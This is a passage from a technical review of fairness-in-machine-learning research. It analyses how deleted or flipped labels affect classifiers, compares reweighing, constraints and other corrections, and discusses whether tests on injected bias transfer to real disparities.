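| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Group B | 1.39 | 0.83 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 0.42, the overall rate in the unfair variant, instead of 0.5. This lowers everyone's odds of a positive label to about 0.71 of their original value. The method treats the groups equally, but a model with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts only people whose original probability was above 0.58. Lowering the cut-off to 0.42 for everyone would correct this. The odds fall less when B is smaller. If B made up 10% of the original dataset, they would be 0.94 of their original value.

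Favier and colleagues prove that reweighing exactly reverses selection bias when the bias has not changed the overall base rate. This condition would hold if the researcher had created the gap by deleting 167 of B's positives and 167 of A's negatives.

Dropping the group attribute has the same effect as reweighing if both groups have the same mix of features and the features relate to labels in the same way. Half of the original positives with any given features then belong to B, so the combined odds are again 0.71 times their original value. If the features relate to labels differently in the two groups, this method can fail completely. For example, if the records that mark the strong half of A mark the weak half of B, a model without the group attribute would give everyone a 50% chance of a positive label even before the deletion.

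An equal opportunity constraint can also leave the cut-off too high when probabilities can take any value, instead of only the two in the example. If the groups are the same size and have the same distribution of probabilities, equal true positive rates require the same cut-off for both groups on the original scale. Training places this cut-off at an original probability of 0.58, where positives and negatives balance in the combined data. Out of 1,000 people at that level in each group, A has 583 positives and 417 negatives, while B has 250 positives and 417 negatives left after the deletion, for a total of about 833 of each.

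The next table shows the original probability that a person needs for acceptance under each method, for two such groups with a gap of 0.2.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Weight B's positives by 1/β | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower B's cut-off to 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Train on A's data alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard reweighing | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Drop the group attribute | 0.58 | 0.58 |
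| Equal opportunity constraint | 0.58 | 0.58 |

All of these corrections restore the original decisions in the example with strong and weak records, because nobody in it has an original probability between 0.50 and 0.58. When some people do fall in that range, only weighting by 1/β, lowering B's cut-off and training on A alone restore the original decisions.

### When some labels are also wrong

Blum and Stangl also consider label flipping, in which each remaining positive in B becomes a negative with probability ν. They test a simple form of weighting that gives B's positives enough weight to make B's base rate match A's. This weighting recovers the best classifier after deletion alone, where the weight equals 1/β, and after flipping alone, but it can fail when the two occur together.

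In their counterexample, the features are perfect and a quarter of each group deserve a positive label. Group B starts with 250 positives and 750 negatives. Deleting two thirds of B's negatives leaves 250, and half of B's positives are mislabeled as negative. B now has 125 recorded positives among 500 people. Its recorded base rate is still 25%, the same as A's, so the weight is 1 and the correction does nothing.

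Of the 250 people who deserve a positive label, 125 are now recorded as positive and 125 as negative. A learning algorithm makes the same number of errors whether it accepts or rejects them, and if slightly more labels were flipped, it would reject everyone in B. A dataset with no gap in its labels can therefore produce a classifier that accepts nobody in one group. An equal opportunity constraint solves this case, because rejecting these people in B would mean rejecting A's positives too, and A's labels are all correct.

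Equalized odds fails when labels are flipped because the best classifier accepts people wrongly labeled negative, which raises its apparent false positive rate in B.

Blum and Stangl's model contradicts their claim, repeated in the conference version, that demographic parity has similar limitations under flipping alone. Flipping changes labels but removes nobody, so the best classifier still accepts the same share p of each group and satisfies demographic parity on the biased data. It is also the most accurate classifier that satisfies this constraint whenever 1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η), which is their condition for equal opportunity under flipping.

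Relabelling 200 of B's 500 positives as negative in the running example sets ν to 0.4. The strong half of B then has 200 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives, so ordinary training rejects it. The strong half of A has 333 positives and 167 negatives. The two strong halves together have 533 positives and 467 negatives, so training under a demographic parity constraint accepts both, as the original classifier did.

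Other work supports this reading. Favier and colleagues show that, under label bias, minimising the demographic parity gap on biased data can lead towards the fair model if the fair world has equal base rates. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study classifiers that accept everyone above a threshold. They prove that if such a classifier satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity on data with positive labels flipped to negative in the disadvantaged group, it also satisfies that criterion on unbiased data. This does not hold for equalized odds.

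Sharma and Deshpande give a condition for recovery under demographic parity that reduces to the equal opportunity condition when the only bias is flipping. Their theorem is sound for flipping but not for deletion, which they also claim it covers. The proof assumes that the bias leaves each group's acceptance rate unchanged, and deletion changes that rate. In the example where p and β are 0.5 and there is no noise, their condition holds even though the best classifier violates demographic parity.

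This table summarises the results. "Yes" for a constraint means that it recovers the best classifier if its condition on noise and group size holds.

| Method | Positives deleted | Positives flipped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity constraint | No | Yes, despite Blum and Stangl's claim | No |
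| Weighting B's positives to match A's base rate | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Weighting the data and constraining the predictions can have opposite results, even when both aim for demographic parity. Weighting equalises the labels across groups before training but still allows the predictions to differ, as they should after a deletion.

### Limits of the theory

The theorem assumes unlimited data. With a finite dataset, large weights make the result depend on a few people. At a gap of 0.4 in the running example, only 56 of B's positives remain and each has a weight of 9. Blum and Stangl also leave open how to find the best constrained classifier efficiently.

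The assumption of equal base rates also matters. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that it is not always realistic, but they cite evidence that some offences are about equally common across groups with very different arrest rates. If only 40% of B had strong records, compared with half of A, the best classifier would have a true positive rate of 0.57 in B and 0.67 in A even before any deletion, so an equal opportunity constraint would exclude it.

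Sharma and Deshpande try to relax the assumption of uniform noise by letting noise vary from person to person up to a maximum. They derive the same condition, with the maximum in place of η. But their argument works only if the best classifier has equal true positive rates in both groups, and equal base rates do not guarantee this when noise varies. Suppose the chance of a positive label is 90% for strong records and 10% for weak ones in group A, but 80% and 20% in group B. If half of each group has strong records, both base rates are 50%, but the best classifier's true positive rate is 90% in A and 80% in B.

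Sharma and Deshpande prove a weaker result for people with any mix of probabilities, covering only the clearer cases. For example, if the condition holds with η = 0.4, the constraint recovers the right decision for people whose original probability is below 0.4 or above 0.6. The result still requires equal true positive rates among those people.

They also prove a version for any family of models, including ones too simple to represent the true probabilities. When only positives are missing, this version requires a keep rate of at least 1 − ε, where ε measures how much the probabilities can be distorted before the best model stops being the best. A gap of 0.2 in the running example would need an ε of at least 0.57, so this version is more useful for small deletions.

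Finally, the deletion has to be random among B's positives. In the earlier case where a researcher deletes 286 positives, starting with those that have strong records, only 48 of the remaining 214 have strong records. The best classifier then has a true positive rate on the variant of 0.22 in B and 0.67 in A, so an equal opportunity constraint excludes it.

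## What experiments with injected bias have found

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes unlimited data. Researchers have since tested fairness methods with ordinary software on datasets ranging from a few hundred records to tens of thousands. Some methods repair the damage from missing positives. But a large gap in the labels often does little harm to the model, and in those cases good performance after applying a method is not evidence that the method repaired anything.

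### Early experiments

Wick and colleagues found in simulations that fairness and accuracy could rise together when they measured both on unbiased data. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and that the proposed method needed unlabelled data that were already fair. In 2023, Baumann and colleagues released a generator of synthetic datasets with different types of bias. Their small experiment suggested that a correction that works against one type of bias can fail against another.

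Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues tested the theorem itself in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They simulated data as Blum and Stangl describe, with three features per person and 20% of people in group B. The label differed from the best classifier's decision in 40% of cases. They deleted positive examples from group B at various rates, trained a logistic regression under an equalized odds constraint, and measured how often its decisions on untouched test data agreed with the best classifier's. With these settings, the theorem predicts complete agreement no matter how many positive examples are missing.

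Average agreement over 50 runs and all levels of deletion was 0.837 with 300 training rows, 0.942 with 3,000 and 0.982 with 30,000. With 300 rows and 90% of B's positives deleted, the model made the right decision for only about 64% of B. Those 300 rows include about 60 people from B, and the deletion leaves roughly three positives among them for the model to learn from.

Even with 3,000 rows, an unconstrained model did better than a constrained one when 20% or less of B's positives were missing. In theory, ordinary training on data this noisy still produces the right decisions until a third of B's positives are missing. At 20%, the constraint has little to correct and can add errors.

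Akpinar and colleagues also deleted 99% of group B, both positives and negatives, and agreement in B fell to 0.694. This left about 60 of B's 6,000 training rows, so the drop comes from a shortage of data. When they deleted only positives, the constrained model recovered the best classifier.

Unequal base rates were more damaging. In one test with 30,000 training rows and 40% of B's positives deleted, the best classifier accepted 80% of A and 50% of B. The constrained model agreed with it on 42% of B, less than the 50% expected from random coin tosses.

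Sharma and colleagues tested nine fairness methods on their 100 combinations of keep rates and ten levels of label flipping. Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and a plain logistic regression was often fairer than they were. Reweighing, an adaptive version of reweighing, and exponentiated gradient remained stable. Exponentiated gradient enforces a fairness constraint during training and chooses partly at random among several models.

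"Steady" here means that error rates and fairness gaps changed little from one level of bias to the next. This doesn't show that a method repaired the bias, because a classifier that rejects everyone is also perfectly steady. Sharma and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reweighing, but it is loose. In the running example, even with unlimited data, it allows the reweighed model up to 16 times the error of the best classifier, a limit that exceeds 100% if the best classifier is wrong more than one time in 16.

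They found that grid search, a deterministic method related to exponentiated gradient, was very unstable. Akpinar and colleagues used grid search in their main experiments, so its instability may explain part of the shortfall they found in small samples. But they got similar results by adjusting cut-offs after training, which suggests that sample size was the main problem.

### Removing people compared with changing their labels

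In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compared the effects of randomly removing members of B and of changing some of B's positive labels to negative. They tested the resulting models on unaltered samples of the original data and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table gives the average equal opportunity gap in predictions for eight combinations of dataset and group. The models are logistic regressions for the first six rows and neural networks for the two sets of medical images. The last column shows how well another model could identify a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

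| Dataset and group B | Original data | 80% of B removed | All of B removed | 20% of B's positives relabelled | All of B's positives relabelled | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
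| Folktables (US employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of group B never changed the gap by more than 0.03, whereas relabelling all of B's positives widened it by more than 0.25 in four of the eight cases. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overrated underrepresentation as a cause of unfairness and that label bias matters more.

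Ceccon and colleagues' evidence supports this for random removal, which leaves B's base rate unchanged, but they did not test deleting only positives, which lowers that rate.

In the COMPAS row, the equal opportunity gap is slightly smaller after relabelling all of B's positives, but the model has become almost useless. Its true positive rate fell from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants. Another model, a support vector classifier, ended up with a true positive rate of zero in both groups and therefore a gap of zero.

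The results differ between datasets because of proxies, the features that predict group membership. None of these models had access to the group attribute. In Adult, the other features predict sex fairly well, so the model could learn to reject women specifically. When all of the women's positive labels were wrong, their true positive rate fell from 0.53 to 0.05, while the men's barely changed. In COMPAS, the features predict race much less well, so the wrong labels harmed predictions for both groups. Ceccon and colleagues confirmed this pattern by removing the strongest proxies one at a time, which reduced the effect of the wrong labels on the gap between groups.

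### Measures for detecting each bias

Ceccon and colleagues also propose three measures that developers can compute without any unbiased data. The first, for underrepresentation, is A's share of the dataset minus B's. The second is the strength of proxies, as in the table. The third, for label bias, is the separation difference, which they calculate from a trained model's scores in three steps:

1. Measure how often the model ranks a positive above a negative within A, and subtract the same figure for B.
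2. Measure how often it ranks a positive from A above a negative from B, and subtract how often it ranks a positive from B above a negative from A.
3. Average the two results.

A high value means the model is worse at recognising B's positives. When Ceccon and colleagues injected one bias at a time, each measure responded mainly to the bias it was designed to detect, although the separation difference hardly changed on COMPAS.

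They did not check how the separation difference responds to missing positives, but the earlier example of strong and weak records with a gap of 0.2 suggests that it would raise a false alarm. Suppose the features reveal each person's group. A model that learns the unfair variant then gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 in A, but 0.46 and 0.18 in B. It ranks a positive from A above a negative from B 89% of the time, but a positive from B above a negative from A only 44% of the time. Rankings within each group are equally good, so the separation difference is 0.22, compared with zero on the original dataset.

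Every label in that example is correct, so a developer who read the result as label bias might choose a method that changes labels, which would make the data worse. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. They give no thresholds for how much bias is too much, and they present the three measures together as a prototype "Data Bias Profile" for others to develop.

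### When a large gap in the labels does little harm

Legast and colleagues' experiments on student records are the closest to the deletion in the running example. Their malicious selection removes the same proportion of B's positives and A's negatives. If both base rates start at 0.5, removing a third of each creates a gap of 0.2, and removing 80% creates a gap of 0.67. The balanced school records have a base rate of 0.81, so creating a gap of 0.2 requires removing nearly half of each.

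The researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on increasingly damaged data and tested them on untouched rows. On data from the two online courses, an uncorrected model remained about as accurate and fair as one trained on the original dataset until the deletion became extreme.

The features include how often each student logged in and how many assignments the student handed in. A student who has stopped logging in or handing in assignments is very likely to fail or withdraw, so most probabilities are probably close to 0 or 1, where deletion hardly changes them.

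To test how much the features mattered, Legast and colleagues removed the eight that describe activity on the course, leaving nine that cover background facts such as region, age and previous education. With these weaker features, the same deletion made the models significantly more unfair. The forests also relied more on the group attribute, perhaps because little else distinguished likely passes from likely fails.

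The amount of data also mattered. Models trained on the much smaller set of school records held steady until deletion reached a certain level, then deteriorated. With the balanced version, this happened at a higher level of deletion.

A gap of 0.2 in the labels therefore doesn't prove that there is anything to repair. Before crediting a method with repairing bias, a researcher has to show that an uncorrected model trained on the unfair variant does worse on the original test data than a model trained on the original dataset.

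Suppose the original model is 85% accurate in B, the uncorrected model 70% and the corrected model 82%. The method has recovered 12 of the 15 points lost, or 80%. Now suppose the uncorrected model is 84.5% accurate and the corrected model 84.9%. The method has again recovered 80% of the loss, but the loss was only half a point, and a different random seed could produce a change that small.

This also helps explain the results Sharma and colleagues report. If plain logistic regression often stayed fairer than models with a correction, some of the harm in their experiments probably came from the fairness methods rather than the missing data.

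### Which methods repaired the student data

Legast and colleagues then applied eight fairness methods to the online courses and the balanced school records, and compared them under malicious selection, self-selection and label bias. Their earlier paper, *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025), had compared three of these methods: reweighing, massaging and dropping the group attribute.

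To create label bias, they subtracted a penalty from the marks of students in B, added random noise and applied the original pass mark again. Borderline passes are therefore the most likely to become fails. This is probably more realistic than changing passes to fails at random, where an excellent student is as likely to lose a pass as a borderline one.

The table summarises their verdicts, which exclude the most extreme levels of bias. "Restores" means the results came close to those of the original model, and "harms" means the method introduced significant unfairness.

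| Method | Malicious selection | Self-selection | Label bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Restores | Restores | Helps |
| Dropping the group attribute | Restores | Restores | Helps |
| Massaging | Harms | Harms | Helps |
| Reversing uncertain predictions to reach demographic parity | Harms | Harms | Restores |
| Reversing uncertain predictions to equalise true positive rates | Mixed | Harms | Mixed |
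| Reversing uncertain predictions to balance both error rates | Mixed | No benefit | Mixed |
| Reversing random predictions to reach equalized odds | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| Replacing some individual scores with the group's average | Harms | Harms | No benefit |

The study plots the results for each method without tabulating them, so the verdicts show the direction of each effect better than its size.

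Massaging fails under malicious selection because it changes correct labels. In the running example, deleting 167 of B's positives and 167 of A's negatives leaves 833 people in each group, with 500 positives in A and 333 in B. To equalise the rates, massaging turns about 83 of B's negatives into positives and 83 of A's positives into negatives. A dataset with no wrong labels now has about 167, all in B's favour. On the science and technology course, this produced a bias against A that grew with the amount of deletion.

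Reversing predictions until the groups reach parity causes the same problem at a later stage. Legast and colleagues found that, under malicious selection, this did even more damage than massaging.

Self-selection makes the problem worse because it leaves B with a higher base rate than A. Massaging and the methods that reverse uncertain predictions can only change outcomes in B's favour or against A, so they add to the advantage B already has in the data.

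Reweighing changes no labels. It exactly reverses selection bias when the overall base rate has stayed the same. Here the rate stayed only roughly the same because the groups on the courses differ so much in size. Removing a third of B's positives and a third of A's negatives lowers the overall base rate from 0.48 to about 0.42 on the science and technology course and raises it from 0.49 to about 0.56 on the social science course. Reweighing still came close to the original model, perhaps because the features were so informative.

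Under label bias, reversing uncertain predictions until the groups reached parity worked best at moderate and high levels of bias. Wrong labels do not distort the demographic parity gap on predictions, so parity was the right target. At low levels of bias, it reduced accuracy on the balanced school records. Massaging also narrowed the gaps between groups, but it barely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly.

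The choice of test data could reverse these conclusions. Legast and colleagues also scored the same models on the damaged test rows from the science and technology course. After malicious selection, both reweighing and dropping the group attribute appeared to lower accuracy without narrowing the demographic parity gap. On the original test rows, these methods had improved accuracy and fairness. A researcher with only the damaged rows would have preferred massaging or parity-based reversal, the methods that introduced bias against A.

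### Conflicting results

The good results for dropping the group attribute seem to contradict those of Ceccon and colleagues. None of their models used that attribute, yet relabelling 20% of the positives among women in Adult still widened the equal opportunity gap from 0.08 to 0.21. The results differ partly because other features in Adult reveal a person's sex so well that removing the column achieves little. Legast and colleagues expect that dropping the attribute would work less well if other features were more closely related to it.

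Dropping the group column can fail even when proxies are weak, if most of the data are affected. Men are the disadvantaged group on the science and technology course and make up 82% of its students. Without the group column, a model that learns from the men's wrong labels also underestimates women. Legast and colleagues found that dropping the column reduced accuracy in this case. Wrong labels for Black defendants in COMPAS similarly affected predictions for white defendants.

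Results for equalized odds conflict too. In simulations by Akpinar and colleagues, an equalized odds constraint recovered the best classifier when there was enough data. Sharma and colleagues also had good results with exponentiated gradient trained under an equalized odds constraint. Legast and colleagues found little benefit from equalized odds, and any improvement in fairness usually came with lower accuracy.

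But they did not test constraints during training. Their method corrects a finished model using only whether each prediction is positive or negative. It can't distinguish predictions close to the cut-off from those far from it, so it reverses predictions at random. Akpinar and colleagues applied a version after training that sets a separate cut-off for each group, and it did about as well as the constraint under the theorem's assumptions.

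The random method also produced no model when the uncorrected predictions for one group were all positive or all negative. According to the theory, ordinary training on noisy data can produce a model that rejects everyone in B once enough positives are missing, so the method may fail when B most needs a correction.

### Why leaving out the disadvantaged group sometimes helped

Two of the studies removed group B from the training data entirely and then tested the model on both groups. Ceccon and colleagues found that, with random forests, this reduced the equal opportunity gap between married and unmarried people in Adult from 0.31 to 0.16. The true positive rate for unmarried people rose from 0.35 to 0.51. But when they compared men and women in the same dataset, removing women increased the gap from 0.10 to 0.30.

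A model trained without any data from B cannot learn that people in B have a lower base rate. It applies the rule it learned from A to everyone. This helps if the features predict the outcome in the same way in both groups and B's data are misleading, but it hurts if the correct rule for B is different.

The Adult dataset may illustrate the second case. One column records whether someone is a husband or a wife, and data without women contain almost no wives. A model trained on such data cannot learn how being a wife relates to income.

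The simulation by Akpinar and colleagues is more extreme because they gave the two groups very different rules. Based on the weights they published, A's best rule would make the right decision for only about 40% of B, so leaving B out would lead to wrong decisions for most of that group.

On the student data, A's rule suited B well. When Legast and colleagues retrained their models without B after malicious selection, the gaps between groups fell almost to zero on every dataset. Accuracy also stayed close to its original level on the two courses with all their features, except after the heaviest deletion. It could drop considerably on the small school records and when the features were weak.

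Equal treatment did not guarantee correct decisions because malicious selection had also damaged group A's data. If a third of A's negatives are missing, everyone's odds of a positive label appear 1.5 times as high as they should. The model then accepts people whose original probability was only 0.4, regardless of group.

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that leaving B out may also be better when some of its labels are wrong. With 20% of B's positives relabelled, leaving B out narrowed the equal opportunity gap in six of the eight cases. The evidence is thin, because the improvement was more than twice its standard deviation in only one of them, unmarried people in the Adult dataset.

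They warn against using these findings to justify neglecting disadvantaged groups when collecting data. They advise reserving scarce, high-quality records of B for testing. Legast and colleagues agree, as long as the data on A are good enough to train on. Without reliable test records from B, nobody could tell whether a rule learned from A works for B, as it did on the student courses, or fails, as it did for women in the Adult dataset.

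## Whether success on manufactured bias carries over to natural disparities

Suppose a software company takes a fair dataset and deletes 286 of group B's 500 repaid loans, which lowers B's repayment rate to 0.2 below A's. It applies its fairness method to the remaining data and recovers almost exactly the decisions that the full dataset supports. A bank has loan records with the same 0.2 gap. The company tells the bank that its method repaired a gap of this size in the test, so it will repair the bank's data too.

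This argument assumes that the method caused the recovery in the test, that the two gaps have similar causes as well as similar sizes, and that the bank has whatever information the method needs.

### The same gap with a different cause

Suppose the company's method gives each of B's remaining positives a weight of 7/3, which restores the original decisions on the unfair variant. At the bank, B's low repayment rate comes from worse access to jobs, and the data has no missing repayments or wrong labels. The same weight makes the model accept anyone in B with more than a 30% chance of repaying, so the bank lends to many people who will probably default. A bank might choose easier terms for B to make up for past injustice, but that would be a policy decision, not a repair of its data. The bank's records could match the unfair variant row for row, so no one could tell from the records alone whether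 the low rate came from resampling or from access to jobs.

In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar and colleagues defend injecting bias into real data. They argue that users who know what kind of bias their data already contain can add more of it, observe how the model and the fairness method respond, and extrapolate back to the original bias. They strongly recommend using only synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in the real data, and they leave a full assessment on real data to future work.

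Extrapolation can also mislead when the effect of deletion is abrupt. In the earlier example with strong and weak records, an ordinary model rejects everyone in B once 286 positives are missing. If the bank's data already lack those 286, deleting half of the remaining 214 changes no decisions. A researcher extrapolating from this would conclude that missing repayments do no harm, even though the model would accept half of B if the 286 were restored.

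A more modest and stronger defence is that someone who knows from archive or payroll records that B's successes went missing more or less at random has good reason to prefer a method that passed a deletion test to an untested one. This reason depends on the outside records as much as on the test. The data must also resemble the test data in other ways, because Legast, Fouss and Calders found that characteristics other than the type of bias affect how well fairness methods work.

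### When researchers choose the bias to fit the method

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) present software for comparing twelve fairness methods in medical prediction. They first tried it on simulated patients, designing each dataset to contain the problem that a particular method is meant to correct. For massaging, which changes borderline labels, they distorted labels near the cut-off. For reweighing, they made the outcome depend on group membership. For a method that gives each group its own cut-off, they gave the groups different score distributions.

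The methods generally narrowed the gaps they were designed to narrow. Souligne and colleagues take this as confirmation that the methods behave as designed. A matched test can establish that, which is useful because a programming error or a bad setting can stop a method from working even in ideal conditions. But a matched test doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real data, or what the method does to data with a different problem.

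Souligne and colleagues then used the software on the records of 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to predict who would have a stroke within two years. The table shows the average change in the gaps compared with an uncorrected model. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Gap and type of correction | Simulated data | Stroke data |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, one method | −0.018 | +0.072 |
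| Equalized odds, several methods combined | −0.033 | +0.163 |
| Demographic parity, one method | −0.015 | +0.061 |
| Demographic parity, several methods combined | −0.029 | +0.159 |

On the stroke data, only 22.3% of the runs with a single method narrowed the equalized odds gap. This may not mean that success on manufactured bias fails to carry over, because the two tasks also differed in other ways. The stroke training patients came from states where relatively few atrial fibrillation patients were Black, and the test patients came from other states and later years. Black patients made up 9% of the training data and 28% of the test data, and the stroke rate was 7% in training and 15% in testing. These differences could make a method fail even if it suited the bias in the data.

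Souligne and colleagues measured gaps across combinations of race and gender, and these groups were also small. If the stroke rate was the same in every group, the test data included only about 50 Black men and 50 Black women who had strokes, so a few patients could change the gap noticeably. The results suggest that tests on matched bias overstate how well methods work on real data, but they don't show by how much.

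### Controls that make the test harder to pass by accident

One remedy for circularity is to create the same gap in several ways. For a gap of 0.2, a researcher can delete 286 of B's positives at random, delete those with strong records first, or relabel 200 positives as negative. Ceccon and colleagues found in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that wrong labels did far more damage than the random loss of people, which is a reason not to rely on a single mechanism.

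At least one version of the dataset should have a gap between groups that ought to remain after correction. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues simulated data in which the groups' true outcomes differed, then added label bias. When the amount of bias was specified correctly, their bias-modelling method removed the added part of the gap and left the rest. The other corrections they tested pushed the whole gap towards zero. This difference between the methods would not have shown up if the groups had started out equal.

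The researcher can also hide the injected bias from the method's designer. One team biases the data and keeps the record of how it did so, while the designer receives only the training rows and returns a model. Complete secrecy may be too strict, since a bank usually knows something about how it collected its records. The first team could give the designer the kind of written description of the data that a real user would have.

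#### Choosing the size of the bias and the seed

For the simulated dataset in *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tried different settings until the fairness measures reached high values. This is a reasonable way to ensure there is unfairness to correct, but the results then apply only to strong bias. If the damage appears only once the gap passes a threshold, as in the example with strong and weak records, a company can show a dramatic improvement by reporting only gaps above that threshold.

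*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, which found that the results of fairness methods were also sensitive to the random split into training and test data. If a method has no real effect on accuracy but its measured effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 seeds will show a gain of nearly two points on average. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the keep rates and seeds before they see any results, and then reporting all the results.

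#### Separating bias from lost data

The comparison dataset suggested earlier is made by removing the same number of people regardless of their labels, so it shows how much of the harm comes from the smaller sample. In the running example, this leaves B with about 357 positives and 357 negatives.

Suppose a model trained on the original dataset is 80% accurate in B, one trained on the comparison dataset is 77% accurate, and an uncorrected one trained on the unfair variant is 70% accurate. The smaller sample then accounts for about three of the ten points lost and the skew for about seven. A method that raises accuracy to 76% has recovered six of those seven points.

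This comparison still favours the smaller dataset, because it has 357 positives and the variant has 214. A second comparison dataset could contain 214 positives and 214 negatives. It would match the variant's number of positives but have fewer people overall, so the two comparisons together would give a better idea of how much harm comes from losing data.

#### Withholding the keep rate

A bank with a natural disparity would usually have to guess the keep rate, β. In the running example, the true rate is 3/7. The next table shows the effect of a wrong guess if the method weights B's positives by 1/β.

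| Assumed keep rate | Weight on B's positives | Original probability that people in B need for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.41 |
| 3/7 (correct) | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 (no correction) | 1.0 | 0.70 |

A wrong guess about the keep rate changes more decisions when more people are near the cut-off. In the example with strong and weak records, nobody has a probability between one third and two thirds, so any assumed keep rate from about 0.22 to 0.85 restores the original decisions.

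Adriaensen and colleagues also found that a rough estimate of the bias probability can be good enough. They simulated label bias with a probability of 0.3 and tested their method with a range of assumed values. It worked best with the correct one, but small errors made little difference. They suggest estimating the probability from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. Learning the probability and the classifier together from the biased data doesn't work, because several combinations of the two fit the data equally well.

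A realistic test would therefore withhold β and make the designer estimate it from information a user could get. If the method needs a sample of correct records, the test should include the cost of collecting them.

### Whether failure is more informative than success

The deletion test might serve as a minimum requirement for fairness methods. Random deletion is about the simplest form of selection bias, so a method that can't undo it seems unlikely to handle more complex forms.

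Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 methods would repair a particular natural disparity. If 27 of those 30 pass a test on bias created by deleting records, and so do 42 of the other 70, then passing raises the chance that a method would repair the natural disparity from 30% to 39%, while failing lowers it to 10%. Failure is more informative here because the test is easy to pass.

Now suppose that the disparity comes from wrong labels, and only 18 of the 30 useful methods pass. The pass rate is then 60% among both useful and useless methods, so passing or failing doesn't help predict whether a method is useful. Useful methods can fail in practice. In the student experiments described earlier, reversing uncertain predictions until the groups reached parity did harm after deletion but worked best at moderate and high levels of label bias. Screening with deletion would have ruled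 out the best method for wrong labels.

A method may also fail because it has too little data or is poorly configured. Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating results from their tool as proof that a method does or does not work in practice.

If a company claims that its method removes any bias from any dataset, one clear failure on a large dataset with randomly missing positives disproves the claim, but no number of successes on that kind of dataset could prove it.

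### Using a test as evidence that a product is fair

A developer who chooses both the bias and the method can nearly always produce a good result. Akpinar and colleagues warn that fairness methods can be used for "fair-washing", or making an unfair system look fair. In their example, a hospital applies an equalized odds constraint when choosing patients for a specialised treatment but uses cost as a stand-in for need, as the health-care algorithm described earlier did. The constraint equalises error rates measured against the wrong labels, so the minority patients the model selects can still be sicker than the others.

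A deletion test could make this worse. In theory, an equalized odds constraint can fully repair the random loss of B's positives. The developer could run that test, report the good result accurately, and sell the product to a hospital whose problem is wrong labels, which the test doesn't cover. A patient whom the model turns down would have no way to find this out.

It would help to state results as claims that others can check, such as "this method recovered the original decisions after positive records went missing at random." A deletion test can't establish that "this method makes lending fair." A buyer or regulator should also ask which other types of bias the developer tried, what the results were at every gap and seed, and what evidence shows that the buyer's own data have the problem the test simulated. The last question matters most, and the developer usually can't answer it without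 the buyer's help.

### What other test data offer

#### Labels from biased people

In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders treated the exam results in their student data as fair because every student had a chance to show what they could do. A rejected job applicant never gets that chance. They expected the participants who guessed the results to underestimate boys because of stereotypes that boys are lazy and immature, and a pilot study confirmed this.

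Lenders and Calders built the dataset because they doubted that simulated bias captures the complexity of real prejudice. They report in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* that some methods that do well in the usual evaluation do less well when scored against the exam results.

*ABCFair*, a comparison of ten fairness methods, provides more evidence of this. Its models learned from participants' guesses about 856 students. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy reversed when the researchers scored the models against exam results instead of guesses. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses also did worse on the exam results. Experiments with injected bias have produced the same kind of reversal, so at least their finding that scores on biased labels can rank methods in the wrong order holds for human bias too.

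This is still one small dataset. The guesses had no consequences for the students, and an experiment meant to bring out prejudice may produce more of it than an ordinary workplace. Everyone also appears in the data with a label, so the dataset can't be used to test how methods handle people who are missing from the data.

#### Census tasks

Large census surveys solve the problem of small datasets. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) worked with models that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. To teach such a model fairness, they generated artificial tables, picked a random column in each to serve as the group attribute, and penalised the model for retaining information about it.

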